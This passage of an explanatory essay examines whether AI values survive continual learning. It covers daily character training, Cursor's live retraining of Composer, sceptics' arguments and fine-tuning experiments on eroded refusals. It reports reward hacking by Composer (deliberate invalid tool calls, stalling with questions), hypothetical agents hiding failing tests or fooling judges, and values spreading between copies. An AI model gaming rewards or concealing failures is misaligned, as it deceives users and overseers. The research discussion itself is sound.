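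Networks may already have some of this structure. Chan cites research by Jain and colleagues (2023) suggesting that further training adds shallow "wrappers" around a model's existing circuits. This would help preserve values that depend on those circuits. But developers do much of their safety training late, so a model's good conduct might itself be a wrapper that later training could easily replace. If so, the case for continual training is stronger for values that developers teach early.

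Chan doesn't think current methods are enough, and she leaves open how flexible a model's values should be. But she sees a chance to develop continual learning that changes a model gradually and only where it should.

### Repeating character training

According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026), character training applies ordinary training methods to data that developers have filtered or generated to show the behaviour they want. The book describes it as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

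*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could require character training throughout a model's use. A model that learned from its work would get a small amount of character training every day before going back to its users. Character training would then again be the last training the model received, as it is before an ordinary release.

The post compares this protocol to a training loop described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). That loop retrains Cursor's coding model but includes no character training or test of values. The post adds daily character training as its own proposal and reports no results for it.

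A simple model gives an idea of how much character training might be needed. Let *v* be the strength of a value, from 0 (gone) to 1 (intact). A share *c* of all training examples teaches the value, and a fraction *k* of the remaining examples, which come from the model's work, rewards the opposite. Each example of either kind moves *v* the same small fraction of the way towards its own end of the scale. The value settles where the two pulls balance:

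*c* × (1 − *v*) = (1 − *c*) × *k* × *v*

*v* = *c* ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *k*]

If 10% of examples teach honesty and 2% of the work examples reward dishonesty, honesty settles at 0.85. If the 10% stays the same but half of the work examples reward dishonesty, it settles at 0.18. A small amount of daily character training might therefore be enough when the work rarely rewards dishonesty, but far too little when it often does.

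If character training stops, *c* falls to zero, and even a few contrary examples eventually wear the value away. The commenter therefore wants character training to remain a meaningful share of all training for as long as learning continues. Real networks are much messier, and Byrnes doubts that character training would still work once the weights had moved far from where they started.

It could also be expensive. Chan says that the reinforcement learning developers use to align their models costs too much to repeat, though a small amount each day would cost less than the full process. The cost also depends on the number of models. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would create 720,000 new versions a day. Even if each model went through character training only once a day, developers would need 500 training runs daily, plus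 tests of the results.

### Correcting faults found in use

Continual training would also let developers correct a model's values and judgement sooner. When the model handles an unforeseen situation badly, they could retrain it to handle similar ones properly. If a fault caused 20 prescription errors a day, fixing it after one day would limit the total to 20, compared with 1,200 if the hospital had to wait 60 days for a new release.

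Developers can already respond quickly by changing a model's written instructions, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that retraining could be more robust. It also cautions that a method that works well for teaching skills may work less well for alignment.

The post lists two benefits for oversight. Stored memories would give monitors more to read, and an agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, provided it was honest. One reader adds that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its outputs do, because that choice is harder to fake. But a model with frozen weights and good notes could offer much the same benefits.

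Several safeguards could limit the damage if the weights did change:

- **A fallback to the original.** *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests letting the last version from before release take over whenever the learning model's replies diverge too far from what that version would have written.
- **Automatic pauses.** The same post passes on a proposal from Pacchiardi and colleagues for circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when a model becomes hard to predict.
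- **Tests of consistency.** Chan suggests checking relations that should hold even when the right answers change. A self-driving car should respect the law in the same way by day and by night, whatever the law is. Similarly, a sales agent should disclose a product's fault whether or not doing so costs a sale.
- **Cheap monitoring during use.** Chan also suggests small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They perform about as well as classifiers built from language models, at a fraction of the cost.

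Chan says that nobody has yet applied the last two to continual learning, and that they probably wouldn't be enough. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* still favors having agents learn as much as possible through text and as little as possible through their weights, because people can read and edit text.

### Human stabilisers and their AI counterparts

The table pairs each mechanism that may keep a person's values stable with the closest measure a developer could take. The two items in each pair serve similar purposes but work in very different ways.

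| In people | In AI systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Values settle in youth | Teach values before release | Standard practice |
| The brain replays earlier experience | Mix old examples into new training | In use against forgetting |
| Important synapses resist change | Penalise changes to important weights | Under test on aligned models |
| People choose their experiences | Train on the model's own output, or filter what it learns from | Cursor uses the model's own output |
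| Values shape how people interpret events | Have the model check its behaviour against its character | Proposed |
| Daily practice repairs drift | Repeat character training | Proposed |
| Old friends and written rules provide a steady reference | Compare the model with a saved copy or a written constitution | Possible with current tools |

### How Cursor retrains its coding model

Composer is a coding agent that edits users' code and runs commands on their computers. Developers usually train such models in simulations, but Jackson and colleagues, who work at Cursor, explain that a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. They therefore train Composer on its work with real users, a method they first applied to the company's Tab model. The process has five steps:

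1. Cursor puts the current version of Composer into use and records how users respond to it.
2. It converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

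A full cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data is on-policy, meaning that it came from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's output would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that had stopped being useful. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

Cursor measured the gains by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. Code edits that users kept rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, both small gains. Response time fell by 10.3%.

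Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. For example, if a success scores 1 point, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0, then trying a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 points on average, which is worse than making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

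In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward function never discouraged further questions. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

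Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't done, so each hack becomes something like a bug report. The company found two unwanted habits and removed them, which supports the argument about quick correction.

The case doesn't show that values survive continual training, because Cursor reports no measure of honesty or any other value. We would consider both hacks small failures of integrity in a person. It would be similar if the nurse jammed her scanner whenever she expected to miscount a delivery. The second hack might even have improved Composer's score on a test of character, because asking more questions looks like humility.

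Users are also better at noticing some faults than others. They complain about code that doesn't work, but they might be happy for weeks with a model that hid a failing test. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is harder to meet for honesty than for working code, since users sometimes prefer a pleasant answer to a true one.

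Release checks could also miss small declines in each version, and these could add up faster than with ordinary releases. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions a year, so it would need to compare new versions with a much older saved copy as well as with the previous version. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and each would need its own comparison.

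Cursor could use its loop to test repeated character training directly. It could train two branches of Composer from the same starting version and add daily character training to only one. After six months, it could give both branches and the starting version the same honesty tests, including some in which lying would earn a higher reward. If only the branch without character training had become less honest, that would be good evidence that daily character training protects honesty during real use.

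## The case that human stability will not carry over to AI

Sceptics would doubt that daily character training could keep a much more capable system honest for decades, even if it kept Composer honest for six months. Some think the nurse's values lasted for reasons that don't apply to a trained network. Others think nothing in those twenty years tested her values very hard. Some of their arguments concern only continual training, but several also apply to frozen models that keep notes.

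### Byrnes's argument about open-ended learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, accepts that today's language models are mostly well behaved. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, attributes this to imitation. The models got nearly all their abilities by predicting what people write, and most people aren't ruthless. He worries about systems that go far beyond anything people have written, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC by inventing one field after another with no outside teacher. He imagines sealing millions of copies of a model in a virtual world for thousands of years. When someone opened it, he thinks, the copies would either have made little progress or have become ruthless. His argument has four steps:

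1. Learning on this scale requires changes to the weights.
2. Those changes have to reward success.
3. Character training works only while a model stays close to the human text it learned from.
4. A fixed judge of the model's conduct would eventually fail too.

Byrnes uses the example of linear algebra to argue that the weights must change. Suppose developers trained a model on text with no trace of linear algebra, then put a textbook on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't extend the subject, because each concept makes sense only to someone who already understands several others. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, so she comes to understand pages that once baffled her, whereas a frozen model processes them with the same weights every time. Byrnes compares relying on a frozen model to having linear algebra invented by a series of workers who each have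 one hour and can only leave notes for the next.

A commenter on Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that these would just be more text processed by the same weights. Nobody had run the experiment when they wrote. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would take so much new understanding, since models already learn the relevant fields in training. Many developers seem to be betting on something similar. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the field now largely treats continual learning as context management.

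If the weights do change, there must be some way to choose which new ideas to keep. Human text can't provide one for a field that no human has written about, and keeping whatever seems right would let errors build up. Byrnes concludes that the system must keep what works, as measured against some objective. Training of this kind tends to find whatever scores best, so "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Composer's invalid tool calls were a mild example of this. The human share of the training would also shrink. If a model's own work each year added as much training as it had received before release, the original material would make up 9% of the total after ten years.

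The commenter who proposed self-verification replied that existing values can guide what a system learns. People often set smaller goals that suit their values, then learn from how well they meet those goals. The nurse, for example, might try to count faster. If she got faster by missing crates, she would notice that this defeated her purpose and change her method. People also learn a great deal from surprises, without imitating anyone or being rewarded. Byrnes answers that surprises change beliefs but not desires, so they can teach the nurse what happens when she skips a count but not whether to care about it.

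He objects that character training relies on the model treating "I will be honest" as a sign that honest words will follow, a pattern it learned from human text. If everyone who had ever written that sentence had then lied, the same training would teach the model to lie. So the further the weights move from their original state, the less reason we have to expect the training to work. Developers might slow this drift by mixing ordinary human text into the daily training, as they already do to prevent forgetting, but nobody knows whether that would be enough over very long periods of learning.

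They could also have a frozen copy of the original model judge the new one. Byrnes thinks this fails in one of two ways, depending on how strongly training pushes the model to satisfy the judge:

- **If the push is strong, the model learns to fool the judge.** Suppose the judge wrongly approves one dishonest answer in 1,000. A model that tries 5,000 of them will find about five that pass, and training will reinforce those.
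- **If the push is weak, the model outruns the judge.** Suppose each week's work moves the model 0.03 away from its original character, on a scale where 1 means the character is gone, and the judge can pull it back by at most 0.02. The model will be about halfway to losing its character after a year.

Byrnes doesn't show that every strength in between would fail, and developers could keep improving the judge. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, simulated a related problem with 10,000 agents. At each step, some aligned agents became misaligned, and a test removed the misaligned agents it could detect. The rest accumulated, but more and more slowly, because the test also weeded out the agents that drifted fastest. When few of the original agents were very stable, much more misalignment built up before the drift slowed. Based on the evidence, the researchers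 think current language-model agents probably don't drift this way, though more capable ones might.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith replies more generally that developers don't need to build systems whose long-term goals would still be safe if something pursued them with extreme force. He argues that this is especially true of systems with intermediate abilities, which he considers the most important to make safe.

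Byrnes believes that language models will never be capable of open-ended learning, but that a different kind of AI eventually will be. His argument therefore has little bearing on a model that retrains each night on one hospital's prescriptions.

### Innate drives that never stop teaching

Byrnes thinks people avoid becoming ruthless partly because of how the brain rewards itself. The magazine Asterisk describes his theory that a "steering" system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, trains the parts of the brain that learn. Evolution largely fixed this system. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that its rewards keep adjusting a person's desires throughout life. On this view, the nurse still helps colleagues in trouble partly because their distress still feels bad to her in Rotterdam, as it did in Porto.

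These rewards depend on what a person thinks as well as what she does, so harming someone who could never find out would still feel bad. A model rewarded only for visible results has nothing similar. However, Asterisk describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

### Herd's alignment stability problem

Byrnes is concerned with learning over very long periods, but a system might also change over a few years of ordinary use. The AI safety researcher Seth Herd uses the term "alignment stability problem" for the task of keeping an aligned system aligned as it learns. An agent with one clear goal would normally try to protect that goal, like the agent in Turner's diamond story. Herd thinks real systems will probably have many goals, as people do, and that this makes stability harder to maintain.

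One danger is that an agent that reflects on its goals and can modify itself might end up with only one goal. Herd notes that this doesn't happen to people, but also that people have limited intelligence and little ability to rewrite themselves. Another danger is slow drift. An agent that guards against sudden changes in its values could still miss small ones that add up over years.

An agent could also keep a goal while its understanding of the goal changes. Suppose a hospital's agent aims to protect patients' welfare, which it at first takes to mean their health. After reading more psychology, it might decide that welfare means feeling content and start hiding bad news from patients, even though its stated goal has not changed.

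Byrnes describes a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If developers keep correcting a system's sense of honesty with new labelled examples, it will eventually learn to exploit errors in the labels. If they stop, the system's growing knowledge will change what the old lessons mean. He sees a similar dilemma in whether to lock in a value such as opposition to torture. Doing so could prevent moral growth and might make the system brittle, but leaving the value open to change makes the system's future aims hard to predict. He dislikes all these options but leans towards continued updating, partly because people already live that way.

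Herd is fairly optimistic that people's values stay stable, at least over a single lifetime. Someone who loses their religion usually still wants to help others and only changes their mind about how. By September 2024, Herd also thought developers were more likely to build systems that follow instructions than systems that act on values of their own. People could notice when such a system drifted and correct it. Herd thinks this would solve the stability problem but create another severe one, because competing people would control powerful systems that could improve themselves.

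The solution also works only if the AI stays willing to follow instructions. Herd had earlier raised this objection to the similar idea of building systems that accept correction, because accepting correction would be one more goal that had to last along with the others.

### Many values becoming one

Reflection could change a system's values without any error or outside pressure. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is named after one such process, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is utilitarianism. Someone starts with common-sense moral beliefs, such as the belief that people should keep promises, help their friends and not hurt strangers. She notices that acting on these beliefs usually makes people's lives go better, and decides that welfare was what mattered all along. From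 then on she keeps a promise only if doing so increases welfare.

The nurse might do this too, concluding that counting deliveries, saving money and helping colleagues are all ways of preventing harm. She would then have a clear answer when they conflicted, but she would also stop counting deliveries wherever she thought it prevented no harm. Unlike someone whose standards had slipped, she could give a reason for each step and would probably defend the result.

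*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could lead an AI agent to reflect in this way:

- Its goals conflict, as when being helpful would mean being less honest.
- Its developers ask it to reflect, hoping that it will come to endorse its values.
- It has to act in situations where people have no clear preferences.
- It changes its mind about what exists. For example, an agent that cares about conscious beings might come to doubt that consciousness is real.

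The results could be good or terrible. An agent might extend its concern to animals, or decide that killing everyone is the surest way to end suffering. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad goals that would give it a reason to seize power.

It's unclear how far people usually unify their values. One critic suspects that many self-described strict utilitarians haven't done so, and that the part of them that argues for utilitarianism conflicts with the rest. This would fit the panel studies, in which people kept several competing values for years. But Herd suggests that people might fail to unify their values only because they can't rewrite themselves.

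### Values that spread between copies

A nurse can try to persuade a colleague to be careful, but she can't transfer her memories to the colleague. Copies of an AI model could do nearly that if they shared a memory store or received the same weight updates.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per day of writing a note that would change its values for the worse. An agent with private notes would write such a note about once every 270 years, but a store shared by all the copies would receive one about every ten days, and every copy could read it.

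Some values might also spread better than others. Alex Mallen argues that an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass this desire on to later copies, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. According to Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a system that was aligned at release could become consistently deceptive through updates to its long-term memory alone.

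Something like this already happens indirectly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes chatbot characters called "spiral personas" that have persuaded users to post prompts that bring out the same character in other chats. Through a shared memory, such a character could spread without users posting prompts.

A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* is less worried, expecting selection among written memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter argues that if reinforcement learning didn't make a model seek power, sharing written memories probably won't either, but admits that the argument is weaker if developers worked hard to suppress values like power-seeking in training and then did nothing about them after release.

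### Why nobody can guarantee an open learner's values

Another argument applies to any learner that will believe whatever the evidence supports. If someone found convincing proof that the people who taught her right from wrong had been manipulating her for their own ends, she might reject much of what they taught. She has no reason to expect such proof, but she can't rule it out, so nobody could guarantee that her values will last.

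Even if designers built a system whose basic values didn't respond to evidence, evidence would still affect how it acted on those values. The argument that such a system is possible is that evidence shows how the world is, not how it ought to be. But suppose a system that values human welfare became convinced that everyone around it was an alien in disguise, and that the aliens were holding the real humans captive. It might attack the people it met in order to free the captives, and its victims would see no difference between it and a system that had stopped valuing human welfare.

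Designers could have the system shut down whenever its picture of the world changed that radically, but it might then shut down whenever it made a real discovery. Or they could tie its values to beliefs it needs for its work, so that losing the values would make it less capable. Neither approach would guarantee that its values last, but the nurse's values lasted without a guarantee.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing a model's responses to inputs can't certify how it will behave after an update. Evaluators also have to examine the weights, the update rule or the updated model. The two-weight network from the discussion of drift shows why. Two of its settings gave the same output for every input, so no test of outputs could distinguish them, but the same small change in a weight affected them differently.

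### Limits of the human comparison

Some sceptics doubt that human values are stable enough to copy. One suspects that people look back at whichever values have survived and call those their true values. Before reliable contraception, for example, the desire for sex and the desire for children usually went together. Many people later kept the desire for sex without the desire for children and felt that their values hadn't changed, though their ancestors might have disagreed.

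The panel studies partly answer this doubt, because researchers recorded people's ratings at the time instead of asking them to remember. Clymer and colleagues also know people who have kept roughly the same values for more than a decade. But a sizeable minority of adults in the panels could have changed a lot.

The human evidence also covers only one lifespan, at human speed. An AI system could go through far more experience. If 10,000 copies shared their weight updates and each did a normal day's work, the model would learn each day from as much work as the nurse does in about 45 years, and it would pass 200 years' worth in less than five days.

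The panel studies suggest a true rank-order stability of about 0.7 over twenty years. If change compounded at that rate, the correlation after 200 years would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, and a person's original values would barely predict her later ones. If people kept returning to a settled baseline, the correlation would fall much less, but human lives are too short to test which is right.

People also live among others of roughly equal power. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A system far more capable than the people around it might find lies that they could never discover. If honesty depends on at least a slight fear of exposure, such a system would have no reason to stay honest.

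But Byrnes also concludes that motives can survive extreme differences in power, though only under certain conditions. For example, he takes pride in being honest even when nobody would mind a lie, and people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. Lee Kuan Yew held great power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes adds that human social instincts have always operated in a human body and culture, so the same instincts might produce different behaviour in a machine.

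### Which arguments also apply to frozen models

Freezing the weights avoids some of these problems, but several return once the model has a lasting memory.

| Argument | Continual training | Frozen weights with stored memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding success weakens character | Applies, most strongly to open-ended learning | Applies only when developers train a new version |
| A fixed judge fails | Applies | Applies to training a new version, or if the judge also selects which notes to keep |
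| Goals drift slowly | Applies | Applies to the notes, though people can read and restore them |
| New knowledge changes what a goal means | Applies | Applies as far as the notes can hold the new knowledge |
| Reflection merges many values into one | Applies | Applies once the agent saves its conclusions |
| Values spread between copies | Through shared weights | Through shared notes |
| Evidence could change any open learner | Applies | Applies to whatever the agent reads or remembers |
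| Output tests can't certify a model after an update | Applies | Doesn't apply to the weights, but new notes can still change behaviour |

Whether human stability carries over to AI depends on how far a system can change and whether people can read what it has learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much more severe when a system can move arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested and stores its learning in a form that people can't inspect. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release such systems to the public, but open-source versions are likely once continual learning is widespread. Companies might also keep such systems for their own hardest research, where outsiders would have little chance to notice a change in the systems' values.

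## How well alignment survives repeated training in experiments

Both sides of the dispute over continual training rely mainly on arguments, but the most direct evidence comes from experiments. Researchers take a language model that refuses harmful requests, train it on something unrelated and count how often it still refuses.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that are now well out of date, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. After training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that had no toxic content but taught the models to put obedience first had much the same effect.

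Training on ordinary data, with no bad intent, also weakened both models' refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training purely for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness.

Those models went through one round of fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples per task and tried all six task orders. Before and after training, they gave each model 240 harmful requests, and another AI model judged the replies.

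In all twelve sequences, the model complied with more harmful requests at the end than at the start. On average, compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B. Task order made a large difference. Science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but Llama finished at 47.7% on average when they came last. Testing each task separately would have missed this effect. Later training could also partly reverse the damage. In one sequence, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task.

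### Two ways to replay safe examples

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then mixed 500 stored examples into the training for each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired an innocent request that sounded harmful with a helpful answer. They used the examples in two ways. In supervised exposure, the model trained on the stored answers. In distillation, it trained to score each possible next word as the original model had.

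The table gives averages over three of the six orders. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, and "innocent" is the percentage of harmful-sounding but innocent requests it refused.

| Training | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: innocent | Llama: harmful | Llama: innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new task | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
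| Exposure | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation kept both models close to where they started, including their faults. Mistral helped with about half of the harmful requests both before and after the new tasks. Exposure nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the innocent requests. When the researchers combined the two methods on Mistral, making half of the stored examples innocent reduced needless refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points in the two orders tested, but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

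Neither method reduced new learning much. Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training, up from 9.8 at the start. A developer who looked only at task scores could barely have distinguished a model that helped with most harmful requests from one that refused most innocent ones.

In the row without replay, Llama became more willing to answer harmful requests, but it also improved by no longer refusing most of the innocent ones. This makes it less clear that training wore away a value, since Llama may have lost a general tendency to refuse more than any concern about harm.

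The researchers also measured how training changed a direction in the models' internal activity. Earlier work had found that this direction, which is a little like the Assistant Axis, largely controls refusal. In Mistral, distillation left it almost unchanged (a similarity of 0.976, where 1 means identical), while exposure reduced the similarity to 0.718. Yet the exposure-trained model complied with far fewer harmful requests. In Llama, deleting the direction removed 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after exposure, so refusal apparently depended on something else after exposure. Monitoring this direction alone would therefore have been a poor way to check whether either model was still safe.

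### Replay, weight penalties and data selection

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety as the first task in a sequence. They trained models on 10,000 examples of refusing harmful requests and answering innocent ones, then on one new task, and compared several ways of preserving the safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests Llama-2-7B complied with and the percentage of problems it solved.

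| Method | Maths: harmful | Maths: solved | Python: harmful | Python: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Replay with distillation | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |

Replay protected safety almost completely and reduced new skill by only two or three points. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, did much worse. It prevented only about a third of the harmful compliance in the maths run, and it reduced the new skill by more than half in the Python run. Changing the strength of the penalty would have traded safety against new skill, but no single strength could have fixed both runs, because the maths run needed a stronger penalty and the Python run needed a weaker one.

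Learning without forgetting keeps the model's internal activity on the new material close to what the safe model's would have been, and it stores no safety examples. This worked well until the researchers made a fifth of the new maths data harmful. Compliance with harmful requests then jumped to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay. A developer training on users' conversations can't be sure how much is harmful, so replay looks safer. Replay also needs few stored examples. With a tenth of the data harmful, Alssum and colleagues found that cutting them from 250 to 50 raised compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But the model trained with replay refused 14.4% of innocent requests in that setting, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

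Another approach is to leave out the new examples that do the most damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each training example would change the weights, and kept the 20% of examples closest to the middle of the range. Three models then learned four tasks in sequence: general instruction following, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over the four stages.

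| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Elastic weight consolidation | Data selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 17.4 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 40.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 14.1 | 6.0 |

Selection reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Before the new tasks, the Qwen2.5 model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests and the Llama model with 3.2%. Compliance also swung widely from one stage to the next, which the averages do not show. On a different set of attacks on Llama, compliance was 5.0% with selection, 27.8% with ordinary training and 31.0% with the weight penalty.

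Selection reduced new learning little, if at all. Average task scores rose for both Qwen models and fell by 0.1 points for Llama. The main drawback was that it required 51% more computation. Unlike replay, the method needs no collection of safe examples, but it cannot restore a refusal the model has already lost.

The most damaging examples were harmless in content. They tended to be questions with very short answers, such as a single label, which were very different from the longer replies the aligned model would normally have written. Leaving these examples out helped much more than limiting the size of every update. For Qwen2.5, compliance was 10.2% when they were left out and 31.2% when updates were limited.

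### Preferences other than refusing

Refusing dangerous requests is at best a small part of having good values. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of preferences in turn, covering instruction following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness, and had another AI model score its answers.

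| Method | Final average score | Average change on earlier sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |

The last column compares each earlier set's final score with its score just after the model learned it. Scores fell more with the weight penalty than with ordinary training but still ended higher, so the model trained with the penalty must have learned more at first. LifeAlign did about as well as training on all six sets together, which scored 57.0.

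LifeAlign combines replay with two other measures. The first multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The multiplier is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.9, so training concentrates on preferences the model hasn't yet learned or has begun to forget. The second measure, applied after each set, halves the part of the new weight change that overlaps with earlier ones.

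This is closer to a test of values, but it still measures what a model writes when nothing is at stake. The patient EVR would probably have done well on such a test. None of these experiments tested whether later training made a model more likely to lie when it had something to gain.

### Why learning from its own outputs changes a model less

The damage from unfamiliar answers suggests that a model might forget less if it learned from its own answers. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to copy answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the two methods differ in whether the training samples come from the target, meaning the answers to be copied, or from the model itself.

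Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. The copied answers it trained on came from a larger Llama model.

| New task | Copied answers: gain | Copied answers: loss elsewhere | Own answers: gain | Own answers: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
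| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The model trained on its own answers lost almost no performance on other tests, and it also learned more on two of the three tasks. The losses are averages over several tests, two of which concern safety. The rest cover skills such as maths, so the averages reflect general ability more than alignment.

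*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. Most tasks have many acceptable answers, and a model that learns from its own attempts tends to settle on acceptable answers it was already likely to give. In one experiment, a small network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit.

Suppose the network sees a 4 and originally answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "5" 20%. If it keeps only its own correct answers, it will say "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25%. If a teacher labels every even picture "8", it will learn to say "8" every time. Both versions are always right, but they are not equally far from the original. A standard measure of the distance is the KL divergence:

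KL = sum over all answers of new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

This distance is ln(1.25), or 0.22, for the network's own correct answers and ln(5), or 1.61, for the teacher's label, about seven times as much. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, a network that learns from its own right and wrong answers reaches the correct behaviour closest to its starting point by this measure.

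They also found that this distance, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much a model forgets. A version that weights answers by their old probabilities accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the model's weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the digit experiment, which may be one reason why penalising weight changes protected safety so unreliably. When the researchers trained the digit network to copy labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so closeness seems to matter more than the training method.

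Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models and tasks. They also found that training on a model's own answers limits forgetting only if those answers are recent. When a small Llama model trained on general-knowledge answers it had written before training began, its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 for copied answers. Reinforcement learning, which generates new answers at every step, lowered those scores by 0.3 points. In Qwen models, writing new answers before each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. Cursor's five-hour cycle, which keeps nearly all of Composer's training data on-policy, should have a similar advantage.

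This protection has limits. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. Byrnes, one of the sceptics, worries about exactly this kind of learning, in which a system moves well beyond what people have written.

Staying close to the original model also doesn't help if the reward favours bad conduct. Suppose a coding agent finishes a task honestly 50% of the time, hides a failing test 5% of the time and visibly fails 45% of the time. If users reward the first two results equally, an agent that keeps only its rewarded behaviour will hide failures 9% of the time (5 ÷ 55). This is the smallest change that satisfies the reward, yet it nearly doubles the agent's rate of dishonesty. Training a model on its own outputs can keep it from losing honesty by accident, but doesn't stop it from learning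 dishonest behaviour that is rewarded.

### How small losses add up

Frequent updates make even tiny losses important. A model that its developer updates every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, goes through 1,752 updates a year. If each update keeps a fraction *k* of some disposition, such as telling users about failed tests, then:

share left after a year = *k*¹⁷⁵²

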